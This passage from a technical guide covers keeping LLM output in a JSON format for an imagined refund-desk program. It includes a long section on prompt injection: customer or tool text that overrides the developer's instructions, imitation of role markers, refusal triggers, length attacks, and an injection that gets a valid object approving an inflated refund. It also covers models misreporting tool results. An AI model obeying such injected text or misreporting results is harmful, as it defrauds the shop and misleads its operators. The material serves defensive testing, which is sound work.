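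*EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test of recruitment tasks, asked twelve models for a JSON object with a verdict on a job applicant and an explanation. Its parser accepted JSON in code fences or surrounded by prose. Eleven models returned readable JSON in 97.8% to 100% of 872 replies, among them Claude Opus 5 at 98.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 100%. The twelfth, MiniMax-M3, did so in only 34.2%, although it could do the task. A plain text search found exactly one verdict in each of its replies, and 70% of those verdicts were correct.

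Returning readable JSON also doesn't mean a model will follow the other rules. In *EHR-Bench*, GLM-5.3 returned readable JSON for 99.9% of the applicant verdicts. Another task asked for a ranking that included every job on a list exactly once, and GLM-5.3 did this for only 318 of 361 lists (88%). Eight of the twelve models did it for at least 359.

*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) tested schemas that real users had written for extracting data from web pages, which are closer to what developers write themselves. GPT-5.6 followed the schema in 98.8% of its replies and broke it in about one in eighty. This is not quite a prompt-only result, because the program passed the schema through the API's schema setting, with strict enforcement off.

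There is less evidence on the newest models. *CueClash* (2026), a November test of how models judge spatial relations in pictures, parsed all 1,800 of Claude Opus 5.5's replies but failed to parse 2.2% of Grok 4.7's. The same share of Grok's replies hit the length limit. Answers to picture questions are probably easier to format than a nested object with a dozen rules, so Opus 5.5's result does not show that it would pass Verma's test.

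### Replies that run out of room

Truncation explains some of the worst rates, and it depends heavily on settings the developer controls. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of answers and finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. About 24% of the replies contained no readable verdict because they reached the 4,096-token limit first.

An explanation of this kind normally takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari thinks the model got stuck repeating itself, a known problem at temperature zero, because its reasoning budget was set to 128 tokens, the smallest it accepts. The 24% therefore reflects an unusual configuration, and normal settings would probably prevent most of the failures. Giving the API a schema for the verdict reduced the failures to almost zero.

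The other model in the same trial, Claude Haiku 4.5, had almost no unreadable verdicts, although it failed every first attempt in Verma's study. A model can almost always end a text with one word as asked and still consistently fail to leave the code fence off an object.

A larger token limit often helps. When *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* held its fine-tuned models to 900 tokens, 2,233 of 11,691 replies needed repair, compared with 92 under larger limits. The number of unreadable replies was nine both times. But replies may still be cut off when a developer sets no limit. *templar* (2026), a system that drafts templates for radiology reports, tried five of ByteDance's Seed models without setting a maximum, and four stopped in the middle of the JSON, one after 21,623 tokens.

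A stop sequence, a string at which the software ends the reply, can do the same damage much earlier. Berriche and colleagues found a test that ended each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 puts a line break in the reasoning it writes before its answer, so every reply came back empty and the model scored 0.0%. It scored 85.9% when the stop sequence was removed and it had enough room to finish.

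### Measuring the rate for one's own program

How often a reply keeps the requested format depends on the model, the schema, the prompt and the settings, so the refund desk needs to measure its own rate. That means running a few hundred real customer messages through the exact configuration that will go live and saving every raw reply.

The failure rate also depends on the parser, so it has to be measured with the one the program will use. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) ran the same 6,175 replies through two parsers. A strict one rejected 58.3% of them, and one that searched for the answer anywhere in the text rejected 1.9%.

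First attempts should be counted separately, because retries hide their failures. In Verma's study, 75.7% of first attempts were valid and 97.4% of jobs eventually finished. The first figure measures how well the prompt works, and the second reflects what users would experience if they were willing to wait and the shop would pay for the extra calls.

The log should record the type of each failure. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) divides 1,440 replies from ten models into 897 that were strict JSON, 269 that simple software could recover, 121 that it could not, 72 that were truncated, and 81 API errors. These failures need different fixes, because API errors are unrelated to the prompt and rewording it does not raise the token limit.

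The parser's error message is a poor guide to the kind of failure. *templar* found replies in which the model had stopped one JSON object halfway through a string and started another. The parser reported this as an invalid control character. It is safer to check the API's stop reason first and then look at the text. If the reply has a code fence, the log should also record any errors in the text inside it.

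An accuracy score should count unreadable replies as failures. Berriche and colleagues describe a test that left them out. Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, but both were correct, so it scored 100%. Its score over all 1,000 questions was 0.2%.

Running each message several times shows whether success is steady. Hosted models vary even at temperature zero. When Ayyagari repeated identical comparisons, pairs of runs disagreed on 0.13% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts in one test and on 5% to 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) make such variation visible by running a prompt six times and calculating the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all correct. If a refund message gets a valid reply in five of six runs, its success rate is 83%, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs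 avoid the failure, so the measure gives 33%.

Suppose, finally, that the refund desk tests 300 messages and every reply is valid. The true failure rate could still be about 1%. If a fraction p of replies fail, the chance that n independent replies all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so a desk with a 1% failure rate would get a clean test about one time in twenty. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives

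p ≈ 3 / n

which statisticians call the rule of three. It gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with n successes and no failures. A single failure in the 300 raises that ceiling to about 1.6%. For Claude Opus 5.5's 1,800 readable replies in *CueClash*, the ceiling is 0.17%, which at 10,000 replies a day would still allow 17 failures daily. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 replies without a single one.

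The trials have to be independent. Ten replies to each of 30 messages are not 300 independent trials, because a message that causes one failure is likely to cause more. The ceiling also holds only for messages like the ones tested, not for messages written by an attacker.

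## How hostile input makes a model break its format

The customer's message and the shop's instructions are in the same context, so anyone who can write to the refund desk can also give the model instructions. If the shop asks for a JSON object and a customer asks for something else, nothing in how the model calculates the next token guarantees that the shop's request will have more effect.

### Which instruction should win

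Developers can label each piece of text with a role. The shop's instructions usually go in a system or developer message and the customer's text in a user message, while a tool message holds anything the model has looked up, such as an email or a web page. Model makers want these roles to form a ranking, called the instruction hierarchy. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises the ranking from several companies' documents. Developers' instructions rank above users' messages, and web pages and tool results have no authority. The ranking is not a standard, and the companies disagree about parts of it.

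Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that the instructions of role i allow, counting down from the highest role. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

At the refund desk, the shop's instructions require every reply to be a JSON object with three fields. If a customer asks for the reason in French, the model should comply, because it can do so within that format. If a customer asks for a poem in place of the object, the model should ignore the request, because no reply can satisfy both the customer and the shop. But an object that approves 5,000 cents also fits the format, and the ranking excludes it only if the shop's instructions also state which claims to pay.

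No software computes these sets while the model writes. Special tokens mark where each role's text begins, but they are in the same sequence as the other tokens, and the model learned in training how much weight to give them.

### Conflicts between instructions

In early 2025, models often followed the user's instruction over a conflicting one in the system message, which is supposed to take priority. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) put one formatting rule in the system message and an incompatible one in the user message, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. Given a single rule, the six models obeyed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the rules conflicted, they followed the system message's rule, on average, 9.6% to 45.8% of the time. Telling GPT-4o that it must always follow the system message's rule raised its rate on simply worded tests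 from 47.0% to 63.8%.

Some of that drop could come from splitting the instructions between two messages. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated this effect from that of conflict by running each task with all instructions in one message, with split but compatible instructions, and with conflicting instructions. On single-turn formatting rules, GPT-4o scored 89.0, 85.6 and 49.5 respectively. Splitting the instructions lowered the score by about three points, and the conflict lowered it by another 36.

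Newer models do better, but unevenly. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts, five times each. The table gives the share of tests in which a model resisted an instruction to change its format:

| Model | Instruction in the user message | Instruction in a tool's result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 97.9% | 87.6% |
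| Grok 4.20, reasoning | 98.2% | 52.8% |
| GLM 5 | 82.3% | 38.0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 85.4% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 62.0% | 1.1% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.5% | 49.8% |

The two columns come from different tests. In the first, the system message stated a format rule and the user challenged it. In the second, an email or web page asked for a change that nobody had authorised, such as a reply in capitals or in another language. A refund desk that lets its model fetch complaints from a ticket system should look at the second column, and Grok's score in the first would be a poor guide to its score there.

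Many programs paste the customer's text into a template and send the result as one message, without using roles. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested this arrangement in June 2026 with 16 scenarios, including customer support and data extraction. The inserted text contained an instruction to drop the task and output a random marker, and the attack succeeded if the marker appeared. The marker never appeared in trials without an attack. When the template inserted the text unchanged, the attack succeeded in 97% of trials on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% on GPT-4.1 mini, 68% on GPT-4o mini and 0% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

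Claude Haiku 4.5 wrapped every first reply in a code fence in Verma's study, so a model that resists an attacker's instructions can still fail to follow the developer's. The attacks' 0% success rate comes from 336 trials with texts written in advance, so the true rate could still be just under 1%.

Formats can also break without hostile input. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, reworded each of 150 prompts in five ways and sent them to five compact models. Where the original asked for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22% of replies to the reworded prompts still contained the correct label. Most of the rest were conversational prose. Rewording a whole prompt may weaken its request for a bare label, which would make the models look more fragile than they are.

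In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) reworded a prompt but kept its JSON rules the same. With the original wording, 98.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies contained a readable JSON object. Two of the three rewordings cut that to about 31%, and the third left it at 97.9%. Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 94.7% to 14.8% on its worst rewording, while Mistral-7B's never went below 96%. These are small models, and a customer cannot reword the shop's instructions, but the results show that a small change in the context can break the format.

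### Four ways to break the reply

A customer may get the model to abandon the refund for another task, such as translating a letter. The model then replies in prose, and a strict parser rejects it. Rashidi's marker measured this effect, but a cluttered context can also make a model break its format. In *Decoupling Logic from Persona* (2026), an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept the required structure in all 20 replies at the lowest level of "context pollution". At three higher levels, it lost the structure in 5, 16 and 19 of 20 replies.

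Hostile text can also provoke a refusal if it contains either material the model has learned to decline or a request to decline. Someone claiming a refund has little reason to want this, but the context may include other people's text. If the prompt contains the product description, a seller who wants to avoid paying refunds could write one that makes the model decline every claim. *IH-Benchmark* includes injected requests for a scripted refusal among its attacks on the user's task, which the 32 configurations resisted 66.6% of the time on average. The effect of a refusal depends on the program. In STORM, the research agent described earlier, a refusal let the user's topic through.

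An attacker can make the reply so long that the software truncates it. The refund object normally takes about 60 tokens, but a customer can ask for a "reason" that answers every point in a ten-page complaint, or include a puzzle that makes the model use up its token limit on hidden reasoning. Heavy demands can have this effect even without an attacker. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to make many replacements in texts, and 995 of 2,958 replies (33.6%) either broke off early or lost their line structure.

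Copied text can break the format from inside. Suppose the customer mentions what was printed on the box, and the model repeats it:

```json
{"decision": "approve", "amount_cents": 1250, "reason": "Box said "unbreakable", lid arrived cracked."}
```

The quotation mark before "unbreakable" ends the string, so the parser rejects the reply. JSON avoids this by requiring a backslash before each inner quotation mark, and models usually add it. A home-made format may have no equivalent rule. If the desk asked for three lines beginning "decision:", "amount:" and "reason:", a complaint could contain a line that begins with "amount:" and states a larger figure. If the model copied that line into its reason, a program that keeps the last value for each name would pay the customer's figure without reporting an error.

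The same problem arises when a program pastes a customer's text into a prompt, because the text can imitate the marks that separate one role's message from the next. Handlebars, the template tool that Rashidi tested, replaces angle brackets by default to protect web pages. On GPT-4o mini, this replacement cut the success rate of attacks that imitated Llama 3's marks, which use angle brackets, from 56% to 12%. Attacks that imitated marks made of speaker names and colons succeeded in every trial, with or without the replacement. Attacks that imitated no marks succeeded 88% of the time when inserted unchanged, so cleaning up the punctuation cannot be the main defence.

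### When the reply stays valid

The most dangerous effect leaves the format intact. Suppose the customer with the $12.50 lid adds text that convinces the model the shop has already agreed to pay $50:

```json
{"decision": "approve", "amount_cents": 5000, "reason": "Lid arrived cracked; refund agreed."}
```

The reply parses and satisfies the schema, so the program pays. There is no logged error or retry to draw attention to the message. An attacker who wants money needs the reply to follow the format, because the program doesn't pay when it rejects a reply. Stricter format checks therefore don't stop this attack, though they do stop attacks that disrupt the desk.

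A valid format is also no evidence against an attack of this kind. Suppose one message in 1,000 carries such an attack, and 99% of replies are valid with or without one. Then one in 1,000 valid replies still comes from an attack. That share would stay the same if constrained decoding made every reply valid.

In one group of tests by McCauley and colleagues, a tool's result contained a request to misreport it. The 32 configurations passed only 45.4% of these tests on average. GLM 5 resisted unauthorised tool actions 91.8% of the time but kept its reports accurate and complete only 56.8% of the time. A false report can appear in a JSON field as easily as in a paragraph, and finding it requires comparing the report with the shop's own records.

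### What training has improved

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow a simple rule in a higher-ranked message, such as "Output must be valid JSON," when a lower-ranked message tried to make it break the rule. A second model wrote each attack, tried it on the model in training and revised it. A short program graded the replies. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On a test of formatting and similar rules in system messages, it rose from 92% to 96%.

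Other results improved less. The score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The trained model resisted every attack in a fixed set of injected instructions, up from 44%, but when the researchers trained an attacker specifically against it, the success rate started low and kept climbing. Adding a second model to check the replies slowed the attacker but didn't stop it.

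Training a model to resist hostile input can also make it refuse harmless requests. When Guo and colleagues left the tasks that penalise needless refusals out of training, average robustness rose to 95.7%, but the score on harmless requests that resemble attacks fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. At the refund desk, each such refusal is a broken reply to an honest customer. Guo and colleagues' check on the graders treated fenced JSON and plain JSON as equivalent, so a strict parser might still reject replies that scored well.

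*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that existing datasets for such training lack conflicts between two whole tasks, and that current models handle these conflicts poorly. A request to translate a letter instead of judging a refund is a conflict of this type.

Warnings in the prompt help some models much more than others. In *IH-Benchmark*, a detailed warning about instructions in tool results raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 with reasoning went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same rate, reached only 35.2%. A developer should avoid telling the model to refuse when it notices an attack, since a refusal in prose breaks the format. The refund desk's model can return "review" instead.

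### Repeated attempts

An attacker can keep trying. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers the chance to 9.5% over 100 attempts, but it is 63% again over 1,000.

Guo and colleagues measured something close to this when they paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. Against the original GPT-5-Mini, 1.5% of attempts succeeded, but the attackers achieved their goal in 36.2% of tasks, with an average of 33 attempts per task. After training, 0.4% of attempts succeeded and the attackers achieved their goal in 11.7% of tasks, with an average of 52 attempts per task. The formula predicts success in 39% and 19% of tasks. The measured figures are lower, probably because some tasks are much harder than others, so attempts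 at the same task tend to fail together.

Attackers can also use what they learn from earlier replies to improve later attempts. The desk should show a customer as little of a rejected reply as possible and limit how many messages one account can send.

### Building a hostile test set

A developer can measure the refund desk's weaknesses with one group of messages for each effect. Every group also needs, as controls, harmless messages that look similar, because otherwise a desk that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

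| Effect | Hostile message | Harmless control | The desk fails the hostile test if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another task | Asks for a short text containing a random marker | Mentions a letter that the customer had to translate | The marker appears, or the reply is not a valid object |
| Refusal | Contains text meant to make the model decline | Reports that a kitchen knife cut the customer | No valid object arrives |
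| Truncation | Demands an exhaustive reason | Is equally long but makes no such demand | The reply hits the length limit |
| Delimiters | Uses the format's punctuation and field names to imitate a field | Quotes the words on the box | The decision or amount differs from the one for the plain complaint |
| Attacker's value | Claims $12.50 but argues for $50 | Makes a genuine $50 claim | The program would pay more than $12.50 |

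A control fails if the desk does not return the correct decision in a valid object. The genuine $50 claim, for example, would expose a model that resists the attack only by never approving large refunds.

The developer should write down these rules before running any test, because it is easy to excuse a bad reply after seeing it. The rules should also cover empty replies. McCauley and colleagues counted these as failures; otherwise, the 1,145 empty replies in their runs would have passed as successful resistance. Before relying on each grading program, Guo and colleagues tested it on replies that should pass and replies that should fail. The refund desk can test its parser and validator the same way.

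The results belong in separate rows, since an average can hide the fact that a desk handles refusals well but pays every inflated claim. Recording whether each reply was useful also helps. McCauley and colleagues examined 10,000 replies that had resisted an injected instruction and found that 79.0% fully completed the user's task and another 16.8% substantially completed it.

A fixed test set also reflects the habits of whoever wrote it. Damianakis and Psounis found that entrants in a public attack competition favoured techniques that standard test sets underrepresent. Some of the testing should therefore be done by people who can see the desk's responses and adapt their attacks. Guo and colleagues offered their testers a shared bounty, usually $510, for breaking each combination of model and rule. Fixed tests cost far less. Rashidi's 5,760 trials cost $1.63, so a developer can afford to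 repeat them whenever the prompt or the model changes.

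## Enforcing the format while the reply is generated

The shop's prompt and the model's training only make a broken format less likely, and a hostile message can override both. In constrained decoding, while the model generates a reply, software outside it determines which tokens could still lead to a valid result and sets the probability of every other token to zero.

### The loop and the mask

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the method in prose, and Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set it out as an algorithm. Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every string the schema permits. It then repeats five steps:

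1. Update the parser's state with the latest token, so that the software knows, for example, that the reply is now inside the "reason" string.
2. Find every token in the vocabulary that could come next without breaking the grammar. This list is called the mask.
3. Run the model to get a score for every token.
4. Replace the scores of the tokens outside the mask with minus infinity, so that softmax shares the whole 100% among the rest, in their original proportions.
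5. Choose a token by the usual greedy or sampling rule and append it.

The loop stops at the end token, which the mask includes only when the object is complete.

The second step is the hard one, because tokens do not match JSON's punctuation marks one-to-one. A reply's first token can be a brace alone, a brace and a quotation mark, or a brace and a line break. The software, which developers call the engine, has to determine which of perhaps 200,000 tokens fit the current state, and the answer changes after every token. Compiling the schema in advance makes this fast enough. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a typical new schema took under 10 seconds to process and a complex one up to a minute. The server can then reuse the result.

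Here is how an engine that fixes the order of the fields and enforces every rule in the refund desk's schema would handle a reply:

| Reply so far | Tokens the mask keeps | Examples of what it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An opening brace | A code fence, "Sure", "I" |
| `{` | The start of `"decision"` | Any other field name |
| `{"decision": "` | The start of approve, deny or review | "refund" |
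| `… "amount_cents": ` | A digit | A minus sign, a quotation mark, "$" |
| `… "amount_cents": 1250` | A comma | A fifth digit, which would exceed 5000 |
| `… "reason": "Lid arrived` | Ordinary text or a closing quotation mark | A raw line break |
| The whole object | The end token | A closing fence, "Hope this helps!" |

Suppose that at the third row the model gives "approve" 57%, "deny" 19%, "review" 19% and "refund" 5%. The mask removes "refund", and dividing the others by their sum, 0.95, gives 60%, 20% and 20%.

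At the first row, the mask leaves only the brace, whatever its probability. In the earlier example, one sentence from a customer made "Sure" probable enough to pass top-p sampling, which ranks tokens by probability. The mask instead tests each token against the grammar, which a customer's message cannot change. The message can still influence which of the permitted tokens the model picks. The guarantee therefore comes entirely from the software around the model, and the same model has no such guarantee when a program calls it without the mask.

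The mask can also hide an error that the parser would have caught. When the model copied the word "unbreakable" from the box without escaping the quotation marks, the parser rejected the reply. Under constrained decoding, the first unescaped quotation mark ends the string, and the grammar then allows only the closing brace. The reply is valid, but its reason is cut off after "Box said ".

The format often allows only one continuation. For example, the text between the decision and the amount is fixed. Guidance, an open-source engine, inserts such text instead of having the model generate it token by token. On one set of simple schemas, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 6.4 milliseconds per output token with Guidance and 15.4 with no constraint. Two other engines, llama.cpp and Outlines, took about 30 milliseconds, so masking can make generation faster or slower depending on the engine.

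### Nested data

The refund object is flat, so a finite-state machine could track it. Such a machine has a fixed number of states and stores only its current one. Each piece of text moves it to another state.

A finite-state machine cannot handle nesting of unlimited depth. If a machine with 100 states reads 100 opening brackets in a row, at least two of the depths from 0 to 100 must leave it in the same state. It then accepts the same endings for both depths, although they need different numbers of closing brackets, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

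A context-free grammar avoids this because its rules can refer to themselves. A rule might define a part as a name and a list of parts. The software that follows the grammar keeps a stack, adding an entry at each opening bracket and removing one at each closing bracket, so the top entry always shows which bracket must close next. OpenAI chose context-free grammars for this reason, and gives the example of a web page whose elements contain further elements. It adds that the choice makes no practical difference for a simple schema.

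A finite-state machine can still handle nesting up to a fixed depth, but it needs more states to do so. In Geng and colleagues' speed tests, Outlines, which turned schemas into regular expressions, took a median of 3.5 to 8 seconds to compile them, while llama.cpp took about 0.05 seconds.

Even a context-free grammar cannot express all of JSON Schema. The keyword `uniqueItems` requires every item in a list to be different, so the software would have to remember every earlier item. None of the six engines in *JSONSchemaBench* supported it.

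### How masking changes the odds

A mask allows any token that can lead to a valid reply, even if the token is unlikely to do so. This can distort the model's choices.

Suppose that "decision" is next and the model is equally likely to start with "re" or "app". After "re" it would write "fund" 99% of the time and "view" 1% of the time. After "app" it would write "rove" 99% of the time and "eal" 1% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Only "review" and "approve" are on the schema's list:

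| Decision | Free sampling | Only the valid replies, rescaled | Masked sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| review | 0.5% | 1% | 50% |
| approve | 49.5% | 99% | 50% |
| appeal | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

When the model starts to write "refund", which isn't an allowed answer, the mask keeps "re" because "review" also starts that way. At the next step, the mask removes "fund" and leaves only "view". Half the replies therefore send the claim to a human reviewer, although almost all of them would have approved payment without the mask.

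In general, if p(y) is the probability of a valid reply y under free sampling, masked sampling produces it with probability

q(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where Zₜ is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens at step t. The model's own distribution over valid replies divides every p(y) by the same number, the overall chance of a valid reply. Masking divides by a number that depends on the route, so it inflates replies that pass through a step where the model wanted something else. For "review", the second step has Z = 0.01, which multiplies its probability by 100.

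Generating whole replies freely and throwing away the invalid ones would give the undistorted 1% and 99%. This would take two attempts on average here, because half of the freely generated replies are valid, but it becomes impractical when valid replies are rare.

The distortion is limited because masked sampling gives the same results as letting the model draw freely and redrawing only when a token is invalid. If 2% of free replies would have broken the format, masking changes at most 2% of replies. Describing the format in the prompt is therefore useful even when software enforces it, since fewer replies then need changing. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the company's server adds such a description automatically. The limit gives little protection under attack. If a customer's message has pushed the model towards translating a letter, nearly every free reply would break the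 format, and the mask has to force an answer to the original question even though the model was no longer answering it.

Numbers can go wrong in the same way. Geng and colleagues imagine a model that is about to write "89,000" where the format forbids the comma, and that writes "890000" instead. At the refund desk, the comma would be worse. A model that tries to write 1,250 produces "1" and then a comma, which the grammar accepts as the end of the field:

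```json
{"decision": "approve", "amount_cents": 1, "reason": "Lid arrived cracked."}
```

The customer receives one cent. Whether such effects make answers worse on the whole is a separate question from whether the format holds.

### From JSON mode to strict schemas

OpenAI introduced JSON mode in 2023. It is meant to make the reply valid JSON but does not enforce a schema, so `{"colour": "red"}` would pass. According to OpenAI's current guide, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit if it is not instructed to write JSON. JSON allows any amount of whitespace before the first brace, so a mask that follows the grammar would not block this. The API now returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the context.

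Open-source developers were already enforcing whole schemas. Guidance, Outlines and llama.cpp's grammar module all date from 2023, and XGrammar followed in 2024. OpenAI credited Guidance and Outlines, among others, when it released Structured Outputs in August 2024.

OpenAI reported the effects of training and masking separately in that release. On its internal test, a new version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas matched the schema 93% of the time without masking and 100% with it. An older GPT-4 model scored below 40%. A score of 100% on this test does not guarantee a match on every schema, but the seven-point gain from masking shows why OpenAI did not rely on training alone.

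On November 5, 2025, Google widened the range of schemas its Gemini models accept, according to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025). Nine days later, Anthropic opened a public test of structured outputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The feature is now generally available on most current Claude models.

### Which rules the engines enforce

An engine can guarantee only the rules it has correctly translated into a grammar. *JSONSchemaBench* tests this on 9,558 schemas written for real software, including GitHub projects, configuration files and the Washington Post's publishing system. Geng and colleagues tested late-2024 versions of four open-source engines, run with a small Llama model, and of OpenAI's and Google's services.

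For each schema they recorded whether the engine accepted it, and whether the reply that came out was valid. The table shows two of the eight collections they tested, one with 10 to 30 fields per schema and one with 100 to 500:

| Engine | Easy: accepted | Easy: valid reply | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama alone) | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
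| llama.cpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 8% | 7% | Under 1% | Not reported |

OpenAI's low figures mostly reflect schemas it turned away. When it did accept one, the reply was almost always valid. XGrammar accepted far more of the hard schemas, and fewer than half of those led to a valid reply. A developer who hears that an engine "supports" a schema should ask which of these two things it means. (The commercial services used their own models, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others.)

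Some of the gap comes from timeouts rather than missing rules. Each schema had 40 seconds to compile and 40 to generate, and Outlines often ran out of time. One valid reply also does not prove that the engine enforced a rule, since the model may have followed it without enforcement.

In a second test, Geng and colleagues excluded the effect of the model's own behaviour. They took the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which pairs schemas with examples that should pass or fail, and fed the examples to each open-source engine token by token to see whether the mask would allow them. An engine is over-constrained if it blocks a valid example and under-constrained if it allows an invalid one. XGrammar was under-constrained at least once in 38 of 43 categories of rules but had compile errors in only three. Guidance was under-constrained in one category but had compile errors in 25.

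For the refund desk, a compile error is much better than an under-constrained engine. The developer sees a compile error on the first day, while an under-constrained engine accepts `"maximum": 5000` and still lets the model write 900000.

At the time, only Guidance and llama.cpp supported all the refund schema's limits on numbers and text length. Engines change quickly, and OpenAI, for instance, has since added support for limits on numbers. These results are therefore a guide to what to test, not a current ranking.

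### What the current services leave out

The refund schema is small, yet the two companies' current documents show that neither clearly enforces all of it:

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| "decision" is approve, deny or review | Enforced | Enforced, except for capital letters |
| "amount_cents" is a whole number | Enforced | Enforced |
| The amount is from 0 to 5000 | Enforced, but not on fine-tuned models | Not enforced |
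| "reason" has at most 200 characters | Unclear | Not enforced |
| All three fields and no others | Enforced | Enforced |

OpenAI's guide omits `maxLength` from its list of supported string rules, but says fine-tuned models "additionally" lack it, which suggests that other models support it. Because the guide is unclear, developers have to test whether their model supports the rule.

Anthropic's server returns an error if a schema contains `maximum` or `maxLength`. Most of the company's code libraries avoid the error by moving those rules into the field's description before they send the schema. The $50 limit then reaches the model only as text, so it is a prompt-only constraint. Some of the libraries check the finished reply against the original schema, but at least one, a TypeScript helper for plain JSON schemas, does not, so a program that sets `"maximum": 5000` can still receive 900000.

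The exception for capital letters applies to lists of permitted values. Anthropic's server may return "Conversation Topic 3" when the schema lists "Conversation topic 3", with no error or special stop reason. The change usually affects a word that follows a space, so the desk's one-word decisions are at low risk. Anthropic advises ignoring case when comparing these values.

A refusal can override the schema. Anthropic gives the refusal message precedence over the format, and OpenAI returns it in a separate field. Anthropic also warns that a schema field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. The refund desk's "reason" field is less likely to cause a refusal if its description asks for one sentence about the claim.

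Replies can still be truncated too, because the mask only ensures that the reply so far is the beginning of something valid. If the length limit cuts a reply off at `{"decision": "approve", "amount_cents": 12`, a program that repairs the fragment would pay 12 cents, even if the number was unfinished. At OpenAI, a content filter can also stop a reply partway.

Some schemas are rejected before generation starts because they are too complex. Anthropic allows 24 optional fields and 16 fields with alternative types per request, also limits the size of the compiled grammar, and stops compiling after 180 seconds. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, since the software must track replies with and without it. OpenAI allows 5,000 fields and ten levels of nesting. Google warns that its service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas but gives no threshold, a complaint raised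 in the forum post *Please document allowed schema complexity*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, checks each schema first and immediately returns an error if it contains an unsupported feature.

The mask also covers only part of a model's output. Anthropic's grammar applies to the final answer, but not to the model's reasoning or tool calls. Tool calls have a separate strict setting.

### Settings that do not enforce the schema

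Passing a schema to a server does not always turn on constrained decoding. At Groq, a company that runs open models for other developers, `strict` is false by default. With that setting, the model tries to follow the schema but may break it. Groq's documentation lists only two models that support strict mode. Cerebras, a similar service, makes the same distinction between strict and non-strict modes.

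A server may also accept the strict setting without enforcing it. *Guaranteed structured output is not working (bug report)*, an undated post on Groq's forum, describes a test in which the user set `strict` to true with a schema for product reviews, then told the model to answer only with a weather forecast in a different JSON format. A mask would have prevented the model from writing the forecast, but Groq's server returned an error that contained a finished forecast and listed its missing fields. The server had therefore checked the reply afterwards and apparently not constrained it. The same code produced the right format on OpenAI every time. In the user's real application, where prompt and schema agreed, between 1% and 10% of requests to Groq failed.

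Groq's check at least kept the wrong reply from reaching the program. In *Structured output not working via the OpenAI compatible layer*, a user of Google's forum reports that Gemini did not follow a schema sent through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, but did follow it through Google's own interface. Another post on Groq's forum, *Structured Outputs ignored by openai/gpt-oss-120b*, reports that the model sometimes did not follow schemas. These are individual users' complaints, so they don't establish how common such faults are, and the companies may have fixed them since. A developer can check for them in minutes.

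To check that the mask is working, the refund desk can send the refund schema with a prompt that demands a weather forecast. The mask is working if the reply is a nonsensical refund object, but not if it is a forecast or an error. A second prompt can order the model to approve 900,000 cents, to test whether the maximum is enforced. Both prompts should go through the same library, intermediary and server as the live program, because any of these might drop the setting. The tests are worth repeating after each update.

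### Real schemas on two commercial models

*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* tested users' schemas by sending 2,761 extraction tasks to GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through each company's schema setting. If the server rejected a request, a script retried it in plain JSON mode, without the schema setting. Including these retries, 98.3% of Claude's replies and 98.8% of GPT-5.6's matched their schemas.

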